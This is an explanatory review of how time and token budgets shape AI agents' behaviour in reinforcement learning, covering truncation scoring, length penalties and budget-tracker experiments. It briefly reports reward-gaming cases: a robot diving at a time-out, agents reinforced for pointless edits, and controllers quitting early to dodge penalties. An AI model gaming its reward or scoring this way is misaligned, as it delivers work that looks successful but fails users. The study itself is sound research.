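One result looks a lot like rushing. A simulated one-legged robot had 300 steps and earned reward for moving forward. The version that knew how much time was left hopped efficiently for most of the run, then threw itself forward just before the end, which Pardo and colleagues compare to a photo finish. The dive gains distance if the run ends at step 300, but the robot would fall if the simulation continued.

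Agents that weren't told how much time was left often did reasonably well, and Pardo and colleagues suggest several reasons. Sometimes the limit is so distant that the agent rarely reaches it. Sometimes other parts of the input reveal the time, such as how far a robot has traveled. And if the limit never varies, knowing the time already used is as good as knowing the time left. A language model can likewise infer the time left from the length of the session, but this becomes misleading once a developer sets a different limit from the one in training.

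### Time limits that exist only in training

Some limits exist for the trainer's convenience. Short attempts give an agent more varied experience, and an attempt without a limit might go on forever. The task may have no such limit in deployment. Pardo and colleagues show that, in that case, the learning algorithm should treat a time-out differently from a real ending.

Many learning algorithms estimate how much reward will follow from each state. After each step, they move the estimate for the previous state toward a target y = r + γv(x′), where r is the reward just received, v(x′) is the current estimate for the new state x′, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. Using an existing estimate to update another is called bootstrapping.

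If the limit belongs to the task, the estimate should depend on the time left, and nothing follows once time is up:

- y = r, at every ending, including a time-out
- y = r + γ · v(x′, time left after the step), otherwise

If the limit exists only in training, the future still has value when the attempt is cut off:

- y = r, only when the task itself ends
- y = r + γ · v(x′), otherwise, including at a time-out

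Suppose a coding agent hits the limit just after reading the file that contains a bug. It has received no reward so far, but the estimated value of continuing on to fix the bug is 0.80. With γ = 0.99, the first rule gives a target of 0 and the second a target of 0.792. The first rule treats reading the file as worthless, which is correct if the work ends there. If users would let the agent continue, training with this rule leads it to undervalue careful work that produces results late.

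In a small grid with two goals worth 50 and 20, Pardo and colleagues gave agents only three steps per attempt, with a penalty of 1 for each move. An agent that knew the time left learned to go to the nearest goal if it could get there and otherwise to stay put, which is best under a real three-step limit. An agent trained with the second rule learned to head for the goal worth 50 from anywhere, which is best without a limit. The standard agent, which neither knew the time nor carried value past the time-out, always headed for the nearest goal, even when it couldn't arrive in time, which is wrong with or without a real limit.

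The second rule also had a large effect on harder tasks. After training with it in attempts of only 200 steps, the one-legged robot could hop for at least a million steps, or two hours. In another task, an agent had to push a cube to a series of targets. The training limit of 50 steps was usually enough for one target, but in tests of 1,000 steps, the agent trained with the second rule reached far more targets than the standard agent.

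Programmers overlooked this distinction for years. A widely used toolkit for reinforcement learning used to report the end of an attempt with a single "done" signal, according to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*. When the developers searched the web for tutorials in July 2022, only one of the top four handled time-outs correctly. The toolkit now reports termination and truncation separately.

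A training method can carry value past a cut-off only if it estimates that value, and some methods for training language models don't. Lamb and colleagues, for example, compare the total score of each finished attempt with the average of its group. With such a method, what the agent learns about limits depends on how truncated attempts are scored.

### When a check is worth the risk

Suppose an agent has a draft that is right with probability 0.70. It can submit the draft now, or check and repair it first, which raises the probability to 0.95. Let s be the chance that a limit stops the agent before the check is done. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. Whether the agent should check depends on s and on what a stopped run scores:

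| What happens to a stopped run | Expected score with a check | Checking beats 0.70 when |
|---|---|---|
| It scores 0 | 0.95(1 − s) | s is below about 0.26 |
| It scores −1 | 0.95(1 − s) − s | s is below about 0.13 |
| The harness submits the draft | 0.95(1 − s) + 0.70s | s is below 1 |

If a stopped run scores g, the threshold is 0.25 / (0.95 − g). The numerator is how much a finished check adds to the draft's score, and the denominator is how much score the agent loses if it is stopped during a check it would otherwise have finished. If the user gives half credit for a stopped run that contains a usable draft, g is 0.35 and the threshold rises to about 0.42.

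A penalty of −1 for a stopped run halves the threshold, because being stopped is then worse than giving a wrong answer. At s = 0.20, an agent facing this penalty should submit its draft unchecked, while an agent whose stopped runs score 0 should check the draft first. Someone reading both transcripts might call the first agent careless, although both agents are maximizing their expected score. Both scoring rules occur in real training experiments, including those of Lamb and colleagues.

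If the harness submits the draft automatically, the agent has no reason to hurry, as long as a half-finished repair can't damage the saved draft. Ignoring the cost of tokens, the check then adds 0.25(1 − s) on average, which is positive whenever there is any chance of finishing. If the tokens for the check cost the user the equivalent of 0.05, checking is worthwhile only when s is below 0.80.

Developers can use this result without improving a model's estimates of its budget. They can have the agent save a usable draft early, have the harness submit that draft at the limit, and tell the agent this in the prompt. If the prompt doesn't mention it, the agent may still act as if it would lose all its work when stopped.

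### What a wrong estimate costs

To see the effect of a wrong perceived budget, suppose the check takes between one and ten steps, with each length equally likely. An agent with ten steps left will finish the check. With eight left, the chance s that it is stopped before finishing is 0.20, and with five left it is 0.50. If a stopped run scores 0, the agent should check when it has at least eight steps left.

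The countdown can run too low, for example when a client subtracts the same tokens twice. Suppose the agent has ten steps but the countdown shows five. The agent calculates that a check would score 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475, less than the 0.70 for the draft, so it submits. With the correct count, it would have checked and scored 0.95. The error lowers the expected score by 0.25 per task, or 25 more wrong answers in every hundred, even though the agent applied the right decision rule.

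An error of the same proportion can also be harmless. An agent that has 20 steps left but believes it has ten still checks, and one that has seven left but believes it has three or four correctly submits the draft. The error causes a loss only when it changes the decision, so a model that always underestimates its budget by half could work normally for hours and then fail near the end.

Overestimating the budget can lose more than underestimating it. An agent that thinks it has ten steps but has too few to finish the check loses its draft, which was worth 0.70. Underestimating loses at most 0.25 here. An agent that is unsure how many steps are left should therefore lean toward caution. If it gives even odds to having ten steps and having four, checking has an expected value of (0.95 + 0.38) / 2 = 0.665, so submitting the draft for 0.70 is the better choice. Half the time the agent will have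 stopped too early, with enough steps left to finish the check, but it would have needed better information about the budget to make a better decision.

Automatic submission reverses which error is worse. Overestimating the remaining budget then does no harm, because the draft is submitted anyway, while underestimating it still means the agent loses the benefit of the check.

### When the time of the stop is uncertain

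Many agents know that a limit exists but not when it will take effect. If the chance of a stop is the same at every step, the agent has no reason to speed up as the session goes on. Kaelbling and colleagues mention that one can read the discount factor γ as the probability of surviving another step. With γ = 0.99, a check that takes 20 steps has an 18% chance of being cut off, whether the agent starts it at step 10 or step 1,000. At any point in the session, the agent should run the check if a stopped run scores 0 and submit the draft unchecked if a stopped run scores −1.

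Frazier and Yu, in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, study an observer who has to decide which of two sources is producing a stream of data before a deadline that is sure to come eventually. The observer knows the probability of each possible deadline but not which one applies. Each observation adds a small penalty, a wrong answer adds 1, and missing the deadline adds at least 0.5. Frazier and Yu prove that the amount of evidence the observer should require never rises over time, and that at some point the observer should answer however weak the evidence.

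An agent that accepts a less certain diagnosis late in a run may therefore be behaving optimally. This depends on the penalty for missing the deadline. If running out of time is penalized less than guessing, the observer may prefer to let the deadline pass, and the evidence it requires before deciding can rise.

Angelopoulos and Kamali (2020), in *Contract Scheduling With Predictions*, quantify how much is lost when the stopping time is unknown. They consider programs that need their running time in advance and may produce nothing useful if interrupted sooner. One can protect such a program by running it repeatedly, doubling the running time each time. Suppose the runs last 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 minutes, and an interruption comes just before minute 63, when the last run would have finished. The longest completed run is 16 minutes, about a quarter of the time available. No schedule on a single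 processor can guarantee more than a quarter if the interruption may come at any time.

A prediction helps, but it matters whether the interruption comes earlier or later than predicted. If an agent expects an interruption at minute 60, it can schedule the doubling runs so that a 30-minute run ends exactly then, which gives that run half the available time. If the interruption comes at minute 72, the agent still has the 30-minute result, though that run is a smaller share of the total time. If it comes at minute 59, the agent loses the 30-minute run and has only a 15-minute result.

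Angelopoulos and Kamali therefore add a buffer. If the schedule aims for minute 54, its last run shrinks to 27 minutes but still finishes if the interruption comes up to six minutes early. A similar margin makes sense for an agent whose countdown is only approximate, and in that case finishing a little before the limit is not a sign of rushing. The agent may lose less than these programs do, because it can usually improve a saved draft instead of starting again.

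### Sensible economy and rushing

An agent that finishes early is rushing if it has misjudged its budget or if the scoring rule behind its choice doesn't match what the user wants. Otherwise, finishing early is sensible.

The agent with ten steps and a countdown of five fails the first condition. An agent can also know its budget exactly and fail the second. Suppose training scored every stopped run at −1, but the user's harness submits the saved draft at the limit. At s = 0.20, an agent that still acts on the training rule submits at once and scores 0.70. Under the user's rule, checking would score 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.70 × 0.2 = 0.90. Improving the countdown would not recover the difference, because the countdown is already correct.

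When both conditions hold, skipping the check can be better for the user. At s = 0.40 with nothing saved, submitting the draft scores 0.70, while checking it first scores 0.57. A developer who trained or prompted the agent never to skip a check would make it worse at this task.

An early finish can look the same in the transcript in all of these cases. To tell them apart, a developer needs to know what the agent had been told about its budget, how much of it was actually left, and what would have happened to unfinished work.

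### Language models as imperfect planners

The recursion describes what an ideal agent would do. It treats the stop as fixed, whereas the theory of safely interruptible agents considers whether an agent could gain by preventing it. The recursion also assumes that the agent knows the relevant probabilities. A language model has no explicit list of probabilities such as 0.70 and 0.95, and it may finish early out of habit without comparing any values.

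In game experiments, models have differed in how much they consider when the game might end. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) had models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known chance of ending after each round. In this game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate. Google's Gemini sometimes worked out how many rounds to expect and weighed a betrayal against the likely retaliation. OpenAI's model mentioned time much less often and routinely cooperated even when it did.

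Evaluators can also easily judge a model by the wrong standard. If players in this game know which round is last, backward reasoning leads them to betray each other from the first round on. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) originally applied that standard to models that cooperated in all 15 rounds. A corrected version withdrew the comparison because the prompts gave the current round number but not when the game would end. Steady cooperation can be reasonable in a game of unknown length. For the same reason, an agent that was never told its budget can't be faulted for departing from a plan that depends on knowing it.

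An agent may plan poorly even when it knows exactly how much of its budget remains. Lamb and colleagues gave two small open-weight models their total and remaining budget at every turn of a set of app-based coding tasks. Before any budget training, the larger model solved 37% of the tasks within a 36-step budget, and the smaller one solved 19%. When the budget was set in tokens, the larger model exceeded it in more than half of its attempts, which is the opposite of rushing. Both models had the information that the recursion requires but did not use it well, though larger models may plan better.

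## Training studies: how limited rollouts shape behavior

An agent could learn during training to finish early, even if no developer intended it. In reinforcement learning, the training program usually stops an attempt at a task, called a rollout, once it reaches a fixed number of tokens, steps or minutes. Whether hurrying earns the agent more reward depends on how the program scores rollouts cut off by the limit.

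### Why training programs cap rollouts

Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) note in *Budget Internalization* that training compute can grow with the square of a rollout's length, so doubling the cap can quadruple the compute needed for the longest rollouts.

Long rollouts can also slow training, because some systems collect a whole batch before they update the model. One long web search can then leave much of the hardware idle while the batch waits for it. Gao, Fu and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in *Beyond Ten Turns* for search agents, which earlier projects had limited to ten steps or fewer. Their system runs rollouts separately from the updates, so training no longer waits for the slowest one, and they raised the limit to 128 steps. *REDSearcher* (2026) uses a similar approach for rollouts that often reach 128,000 tokens. *FALCA* (2026) also lets rollouts proceed independently,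 but it still sets a time limit on each one so that slow web pages can't block the rest.

### How a cut-off rollout changes the model

Many of the studies below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it, which compares several rollouts of the same task with one another. Rollout i gets a reward R_i and an advantage A_i:

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

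Training makes the text of a rollout with a positive advantage more likely, and the text of one with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose eight rollouts attempt a hard problem. Two finish with the right answer, one finishes with a wrong answer, and five reach the token limit. If a truncated rollout counts as a failure, the two right answers score 1 and the other six rollouts score 0. The mean is 0.25, and the advantages are about +1.73 for each right answer and −0.58 for each of the others. A sound line of reasoning that needed another thousand tokens therefore gets the same negative advantage as a wrong guess.

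The program can instead leave truncated rollouts out of the update. If it also averages over only the three rollouts that finished, each right answer gets +0.71 and the wrong one gets −1.41. This penalizes the wrong guess more heavily and doesn't penalize the five truncated rollouts at all.

When all eight rollouts reach the limit and score 0, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. The pressure toward short answers comes from problems where a few rollouts succeed quickly while the others reach the limit.

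### Penalties for length

*DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, at first penalized truncated answers. This added noise, because the model could lose reward for good reasoning that ran long. Leaving truncated answers out of the update, a method called overlong filtering, raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 30% to 36%.

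DAPO also introduced a penalty that grows as an answer nears the limit. The limit is 20,480 tokens, and the last 4,096 of them form a penalty zone. An answer of n tokens gets 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, plus:

- 0, if n is at most 16,384
- (16,384 − n) / 4,096, if n is between 16,384 and 20,480
- −1, if n is above 20,480

Under this formula, a right answer of 18,432 tokens scores 0.5, and one that uses the full 20,480 scores 0. A wrong answer that ends before the penalty zone scores −1, while an answer that runs past the limit unfinished scores −2, so even a guess with no chance of being right scores higher than running out of room.

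DAPO added its techniques one at a time. Adding the penalty to a recipe that already included filtering raised the AIME score from 38% to 41%.

*VL Norm* (2025) found neither technique effective in tests with a three-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic puzzle. Filtering produced the longest answers and the penalty the shortest, which limited both exploration and performance. The smaller model and different task could explain why the scores conflict with DAPO's. The effect on length is what one would expect from the incentives.

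*Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that penalizing only overspending can encourage a controller to give up on hard tasks. The controller steers a separate reasoning model and can end its work, so it can avoid the penalty by stopping before a question is solved. Few published rewards address premature stopping as directly as the paper's, which also falls when a wrong answer leaves much of the budget unused. A wrong answer after a tenth of the budget therefore scores worse than a wrong answer after all of it. The reward makes no adjustment when spending is within 10% of the budget.

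### Credit only for deliberate submissions

Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) extends filtering from single answers to a coding agent. The agent gets a reward of 1 if its code change passes a selection of the project's tests and 0 if it doesn't. The training update excludes every rollout that reaches the maximum context, the maximum number of steps or a 20-minute time limit.

In coding tasks, another option is to run the tests on whatever code exists at the cut-off and give credit for it. Together AI warns that an agent may write a correct change in its first ten steps without realizing it, then edit unrelated files until the limit. If the tests still pass, the reward reinforces the pointless edits along with the fix. In a test on a 14-billion-parameter model, filtering prevented or delayed a collapse in reward during training.

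Filtering also strengthens the agent's incentive to check its work. A check that runs past the limit is not penalized, while a careless wrong submission scores 0. In the earlier example, where a draft is right 70% of the time, checking would earn a higher average score than submitting the draft unchecked, however likely a cut-off was, provided the program averages over finished rollouts only.

Over the course of training, the agent took more steps and wrote less text in each. It also learned to consider edge cases and run a project's existing tests. This is the opposite of rushing, but Together AI presents the testing habits as anecdotes, and the reward for passing tests could have produced them even without the filter.

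### How the Kimi models learn to economize

Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, has used several ways of rewarding economy. It trained Kimi K2 in 2025 with a token budget for each sample. For its search agent of the same year, Moonshot AI's *Kimi Researcher* gives a reward that favors shorter successes. In a correct rollout of T steps, step i receives

r · γ^(T − i)

where r is the reward for the result and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.98, a value chosen here for illustration, the first step of a 20-step success earns 0.68r and the first step of a 60-step success earns 0.30r. The last step earns the full r in both.

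The decay applies only to correct rollouts, so an agent gains nothing by quitting early with a wrong answer. But each step spent checking reduces the reward for a correct one. With the same γ, an agent whose draft is right 70% of the time should still run a check that raises this to 95%, as long as the check takes no more than 15 steps.

Kimi K3, a 2026 model, was trained with a harsher rule. According to Lamb and colleagues, Moonshot AI trained a separate expert for each effort level, with a fixed penalty for exceeding the budget, and then combined the experts into one model. In Lamb and colleagues' version of this rule, every rollout over budget scores −1 whether or not it succeeds, so a failed attempt within the budget scores better than a success that is one step late. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, also from 2026, has a penalty that grows linearly with resource use from the first action. Length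 penalties are therefore used beyond small academic experiments, although both of these descriptions are second-hand.

### The same model under four scoring rules

The clearest comparison of the scoring rules comes from Zavidnyi and colleagues. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, an open-weight model with four billion parameters, on mathematics problems with a cap of 8,000 tokens, and changed only how they treated truncated rollouts. They then tested each version on 60 AIME problems under several token limits.

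| Treatment of truncated rollouts | Score with 8,000 tokens | Score with 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No training (original model) | 9.2% | 78.8% |
| Count as failures | 50.4% | 56.5% |
| Penalty over the last 512 tokens | 44.2% | 50.0% |
| Left out of the update | 38.3% | 59.7% |
| Program forces an answer and scores it | 7.0% | 77.2% |

Counting truncated rollouts as failures makes the model perform far better within the cap but far worse at limits well beyond it. The trained model stops improving once the limit reaches 16,000 tokens, while the original keeps improving up to 64,000. Leaving truncated rollouts out raises the large-budget score by only about three points. Each score is uncertain by about ten points either way, and each version comes from a single training run, so the three-point gain is weak evidence that leaving them out helps.

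Forcing an answer has a different effect. When a rollout reaches the cap, the program ends the reasoning, gives the model up to 120 more tokens to state an answer, and scores that answer. A model trained this way keeps nearly all of its ability to use a large budget but doesn't learn to finish within a small one. This fits the theoretical result that an agent has no reason to hurry if the harness submits its draft at the limit. A developer who uses this method would need to force answers in deployment too, because otherwise the model is no better than the original at finishing within 8,000 tokens.

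The damage also depends on how often the cap cuts rollouts off. Zavidnyi and colleagues trained a version of the model on each of three problem sets. The original model's answers ran past 8,000 tokens 24% of the time on the first set, 79% on the second and 99% on the third. At 64,000 tokens, the trained versions scored 6.8, 22.3 and 24.2 points below the original, respectively. The sets also differ in difficulty, so how often answers were cut off may not explain the whole pattern.

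Another remedy is to penalize the model for drifting from the original. With the stronger penalty, the trained model scored 70.1% with 64,000 tokens but only 32.4% with 8,000. No method kept both the full gain within the cap and the original model's performance beyond it.

### Short reasoning and interrupted reasoning

A cap could do harm because the model learns from short answers, or because it learns from answers given before the reasoning is complete. To separate these possibilities, Zavidnyi and colleagues trained two more versions without reinforcement learning. Both learned to imitate the model's own correct answers, with at most about 4,000 tokens of reasoning. One version learned from answers that had ended naturally. For the other, the researchers cut off longer attempts at 4,096 tokens, made the model answer, and kept only the attempts where the answer was correct.

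With 64,000 tokens, the version trained on attempts that ended naturally scored 83.0%, slightly above the original model, while the version trained on interrupted attempts scored 40.4%. The harm came from examples in which the model commits to an answer before it has finished working it out, which is close to what developers mean by rushing. Short examples did no harm by themselves.

This also weakens the idea that the effect is peculiar to GRPO. Zavidnyi and colleagues removed one suspected flaw in the algorithm, the way it averages over an answer's length, and this made almost no difference.

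### Agents with more room than they trained with

If training under a cap explains rushing in deployment, the rushing has to persist when the real limit is larger. Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Thinking vs. Doing* with agents that operate websites. They trained agents based on Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight Google model, on 750 tasks from WebArena, a set of simulated websites, with limits of 5, 10 or 20 steps. They then tested the agents on 62 other WebArena tasks with a limit of 30 steps, well above the six or so that most WebArena tasks take.

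The agent trained with a five-step limit learned quickly and then got worse with further training. In tests, it often ended tasks prematurely with many steps left. The agent trained with a 20-step limit learned more slowly and at first explored by, for example, clicking random links. The longer limit helped most on complex sites and made little difference on simple ones.

These agents learned only from successful rollouts. The update ignored all failures, so truncated attempts were not penalized. The five-step agent still learned to stop early, so a penalty is not necessary for this effect.

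This seems to conflict with the finding that short, naturally completed answers do no harm. One difference is that Shen and colleagues repeated the cycle, so each round trained on rollouts from an agent that the previous round had made hastier, while Zavidnyi and colleagues trained on a single collection of answers from the original model. Repetition might compound a small bias toward stopping, though neither group tested this. Shen and colleagues also attribute part of the five-step agent's decline to its having fewer and shorter examples to learn from.

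The agent sometimes stopped too early even before this training. When Shen and colleagues asked the untrained agent to reconsider each time it said it had finished, it changed its action about a quarter of the time, and repeated checks raised its success rate from about 23% to at least 28%. The cap therefore doesn't always cause the early stops seen after capped training.

A higher fixed step limit doesn't solve the problem. On WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on real websites, the untrained agent succeeded 55.8% of the time. Training with a limit of ten steps raised this to 59.1%, and the agent used fewer steps as training went on. Training with a limit of 30 steps lowered it to 45.2%, because the agent drifted into aimless exploration.

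Shen and colleagues did better by raising the limit during training. Their preferred schedule allows 10 steps in the first round, 20 in the second, and 30 from the third on. The resulting agent reached 64.8%. Its rollouts became shorter and then longer again as the limit rose, and it learned to go back and try another page instead of staying with the first one it found. A slower schedule that adds one step per round scored 2.75 points lower on the WebArena test, a difference of fewer than two tasks out of 62. *KLong* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also works up to very long tasks in stages. It first trains an agent to imitate pieces of long rollouts and then uses progressive reinforcement learning.

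Results from Gao and colleagues suggest that training search agents with a generous limit can help if the tasks require it. During training, their agent came to make more than 100 tool calls and write more than 400,000 tokens in some rollouts. Its score on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for AI assistants, rose by 15 points to 58.7. On one difficult question, it found the answer and then used further steps to verify it. Search-R1, an earlier agent trained with a limit as low as four steps, made only vague searches on the same question and invented conclusions.

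That comparison can't isolate the effect of the step limit, because Search-R1 could search but not open web pages. *Unlocking Long-Horizon Agentic Search with Large-Scale End-to-End RL*, a conference paper on the same project, attributes the agent's abilities to the 128-step limit and a new method for generating hard questions.

The evidence from single-answer reasoning is more tightly controlled. Zavidnyi and colleagues trained three small models with two token caps each and ran each combination three times. All 18 trained models beat their originals at test limits near the training cap and fell behind them at larger limits. Qwen3.5-4B, trained with a 4,000-token cap, scored 34.8 points above the original when both were limited to 4,000 tokens and 30.2 points below it when both were limited to 64,000. At the larger limit, it used about 5,000 tokens on average, compared with the original's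 27,000.

The trained model stops too soon, but the training also changed how it reasons. Zavidnyi and colleagues deleted its final answer, added the word "Wait" and let it continue, up to four times. It wrote about 2,600 more tokens per AIME problem but scored no better with the large limit. If the same is true of agents, telling them to keep going would lengthen sessions but not necessarily improve the work.

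On other tasks, the shorter reasoning lowered scores only slightly. After training with the 8,000-token cap, the same model scored 2.2 points below the original on graduate-level science questions with a 64,000-token limit, and it used 4,560 tokens per question instead of 11,150. On programming problems, it lost one point and used less than a quarter of the tokens. A developer who saw only the shorter answers couldn't tell that the training had done more harm on AIME than on these tasks.

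### Training with a stated budget

The models above were trained under a cap but were not necessarily told what it was. Other methods put the budget in the prompt and reward the model for staying within it. Lamb and colleagues count L1, a 2025 method by Aggarwal and Welleck, among the methods that train a reasoning model to keep a single answer within a token budget.

The choice of reward also matters. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 doesn't reliably follow a budget given in its prompt, and tests two rewards in a small training experiment. Rewarding any answer shorter than the budget led to very short, unhelpful answers. Rewarding answers whose length was close to the budget led to consistent adherence, and the trained model sometimes checked in its reasoning whether it was still within the limit. The first reward gives the model a reason to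 stop far short of the budget unless something else in the reward offsets this, while the second does not.

*BudgetThinker* (2025) inserts special tokens into the model's reasoning to count down the remaining budget in eighths, from seven eighths to one eighth. The model trains with these markers and a length penalty, so it has a chance to learn what each marker implies for the remaining work.

Lamb and colleagues extended this approach to agents, with budgets for steps, tool calls or tokens. They trained on several budgets and compared ten budget-related rewards. Since the best reward differed from one budget to another, they measured how far each reward fell short of the best one on average:

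- 7.56 percentage points for stopping every rollout at the budget and scoring the result
- 3.33 points for letting rollouts run over and scoring those at 0
- 6.00 points for letting rollouts run over and scoring those at −1

Letting rollouts continue past the limit helped, probably because the agent also learned from its later actions. Agents trained with the score of −1 generally stayed within budget most often, but they solved fewer tasks in time. Lamb and colleagues suggest that this heavy penalty made the agents hesitant near the limit.

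The agents adjusted to the budget they were given instead of learning one short length. Several of the trained agents batched about 1.9 tool calls into each step when they had ten steps, and about 1.5 or 1.6 when they had 32. They also handled budgets they hadn't seen in training. On a harder set of tasks, the larger model's success kept rising as the budget grew beyond 29 steps, the largest it had trained on. Training across many stated budgets may therefore avoid the rigidity that a single cap produces, though the two sets of experiments use different tasks and don't test this directly.

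### What the habit attaches to

A low countdown can cause rushing only if the agent's behavior depends on the number, and direct evidence shows that training can create this dependence. Lamb and colleagues let rollouts continue past the stated budget to measure how often their agents kept to it. The trained agents often finished within the budget even without a cutoff. Greater resource use generally went with more solved tasks, so an agent that obeyed a budget set too low would likely solve fewer of them.

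Zavidnyi and colleagues found a drawback of this kind in a version of Qwen3.5-4B trained with a 4,000-token cap and a prompt sentence stating that cap. They tested it with a real limit of 64,000 tokens. When the prompt contained the sentence, the model used 2,500 tokens on average and solved 38.3% of the AIME problems. Without the sentence, it used 5,600 tokens and solved 52.2%. The sentence had little effect on the original model, whose average fell from 27,300 tokens to 23,400 with no change in accuracy.

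However, most of the shortening didn't depend on the budget sentence. Without it, the trained model still used about a fifth as many tokens as the original, and including it shortened the answers further. Hiding the countdown from such a model would remove only some of the problem. In a related test, moving the sentence to the system prompt or the user's message made only a marginal difference to the length and accuracy of the answers.

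Session length is a plausible cue, but the evidence for it is much weaker. The web agents of Shen and colleagues saw a list of all their past actions, so they could have learned to stop after about five of them, but they could equally have learned to accept the first answer that looked adequate. Zavidnyi and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their own work, where the measurements can't show whether a model represents the cap or has only learned to reason more briefly. Adding a few harmless actions to the start of a session would help distinguish the two explanations for the web agents' behavior, because only an agent that tracks session length should then stop sooner.

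### From these models to Claude Sonnet 4.5

The experiments give direct evidence that training under a cap can make a model finish early, and that this effect can persist when the limit is raised. They also show that stating a number can control a model's behavior after it has been trained with such numbers. The experiments used models of roughly 4 to 12 billion parameters, and the most careful ones studied single answers rather than agents that work for hours.

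Whether the same process explains Claude Sonnet 4.5's behavior can only be inferred. Cognition was guessing about the model's training from how it behaved in use. Anthropic said for a time that it had trained Claude to use its countdown, and training with a stated budget made small models sensitive to one. But Anthropic described the aim as getting Claude to persist to the end of a task.

If training rollouts ended when the context window filled up, a low countdown of remaining context would have reliably meant that the attempt was about to end, and submitting something before then would have earned more reward. In a harness that compacts the session, a low countdown no longer means that. To test whether this difference matters, researchers could train two copies of one model with the same countdown, one on rollouts that end at the limit and one on rollouts that continue after compaction,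 and compare how they behave as the number falls. Only Anthropic could run this test on Sonnet 4.5.

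## Experiments that tell a model its budget or deadline

A message about a limit can give an agent information, an instruction or pressure. "12 tool calls remaining" is information, and the agent has to work out what to do with it. "Make one more search, then answer" is an instruction that an agent can follow without knowing its budget. "We lose the client if this isn't finished within the hour" is mainly pressure, because it raises the stakes and gives only a rough deadline.

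Most real messages combine these elements, so an experiment can show that a message changed an agent's behavior without showing which part caused the change. An agent that stops early after reading a low count and advice to wrap up may have reacted to the count, the advice or both. Developers need to know which, because correcting a figure helps an agent that misjudges its budget but does little for one that is following bad advice or reacting to an alarming tone.

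### Agents that leave most of a budget unused

In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave web-search agents a fixed budget of calls for each of two tools. The search tool returned titles, snippets and URLs, and the browse tool returned the content of a page. A run ended when the agent answered or either budget ran out. The main tests used three models from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.

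The standard agent receives no information about its budget. The researchers also tested a version with a Budget Tracker, which shows the agent what it has used and what remains. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 1,266 questions of BrowseComp, the results were:

| Agent | Budget per tool | Correct answers | Searches per question | Pages browsed per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
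| Standard | 10 | 10.3% | 7.87 | 0.60 | 5.2¢ |
| Standard | 30 | 10.5% | 13.77 | 1.33 | 8.0¢ |
| Standard | 100 | 12.6% | 14.24 | 1.36 | 9.9¢ |
| With tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 8.48 | 1.09 | 6.8¢ |

Raising the standard agent's budget from 30 to 100 added only about half a search per question. The agent usually stopped with tool calls and context space left, either because it had an answer that looked good enough or because it was stuck. So an agent can stop too soon even when it isn't shown a countdown.

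If an agent can't detect its search budget, raising the budget changes only the runs that would have hit the old limit. With a budget of either 30 or 100, the agent receives the same input until it attempts its 31st search. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the 30-search limit on only 9% of the questions and the 50-search limit on fewer than 1%.

Gemini 2.5 Flash searched much more, reaching the 30-search limit on 43% of the questions. With a budget of 100, its average rose from about 23 searches to 30, but its accuracy rose only from 9% to 10%. Some agents therefore leave a larger budget unused, while others use it for searches that don't help much.

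### What the tracker tells the agent

After every tool response, the tracker adds a short block with the number of searches and page visits used and remaining. The prompt also contains guidelines for four levels of budget:

- With at least 70% left, the agent should explore broadly, with three to five varied queries at a time and up to two or three pages.
- Between 30% and 70%, it should make two or three more precise queries and visit one or two pages.
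- Between 10% and 30%, it should make one focused query and visit at most one page, to verify a critical fact or settle on an answer.
- Below 10%, it should use a tool only if that is essential, and answer "None" if it is still uncertain and has no usable tool.

Suppose an agent starts with ten queries. It might send two batches of three, which leaves four. With 40% of its budget left, it sends two precise queries. With two left, it uses one to check its answer. It has used nine queries in total, and it made its broad searches early, while it could still follow up on the results.

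The tracker therefore combines budget figures with detailed guidelines. Liu and colleagues present it as a test of budget awareness, but they don't test the figures and the guidelines separately. The advice to start broadly and finish with a check might help even an agent that never saw the figures.

With 100 calls per tool, the tracker improved accuracy in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks. The gains were small, from 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points, and some were no larger than the variation between runs. But each score is an average of three runs, and gains in all nine combinations would be surprising if the tracker had no effect.

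In the table above, the tracked agent with ten calls per tool matches the standard agent with 100 and costs 31% less. The comparison where both agents have ten calls per tool is more relevant to rushing. The tracked agent made slightly more searches than the standard agent and browsed nearly twice as many pages. Showing the agent a countdown from ten along with these guidelines led it to do more work before answering.

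### A firm limit on coding work

The largest gain came on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent has to fix a reported problem in a software project. Liu and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash Preview on all 500. With a cap of 50 command-line calls, the standard agent solved 36.8% of the tasks and the agent with the tracker solved 55.4%. Both used about 46 calls on average.

The cap mattered here, since raising it to 70 calls lifted the standard agent to 63.0% without a tracker. Many of its runs must therefore have needed more than 50 calls. An agent that doesn't know about the cap may still be investigating when the harness stops it, while the tracked agent can submit a fix in time. This explanation is likely but unconfirmed, because the results don't include how many runs ended at the cap. It fits the theory that knowing about a firm limit helps most when the agent would otherwise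 lose unfinished work.

In a customer-service test of 114 retail tasks, the standard agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, performed identically with caps of 30 and 50 calls because it used fewer than seven on average. Adding the tracker still raised its success rate from 59.0% to 61.4% with the cap of 30, and to 63.2% with the cap of 50. This improvement can't have come from helping the agent finish before a cut-off. The agent may have worked more carefully because it knew it had plenty of calls left, or the extra guidance may have helped by itself.

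### Planning and verification in BATS

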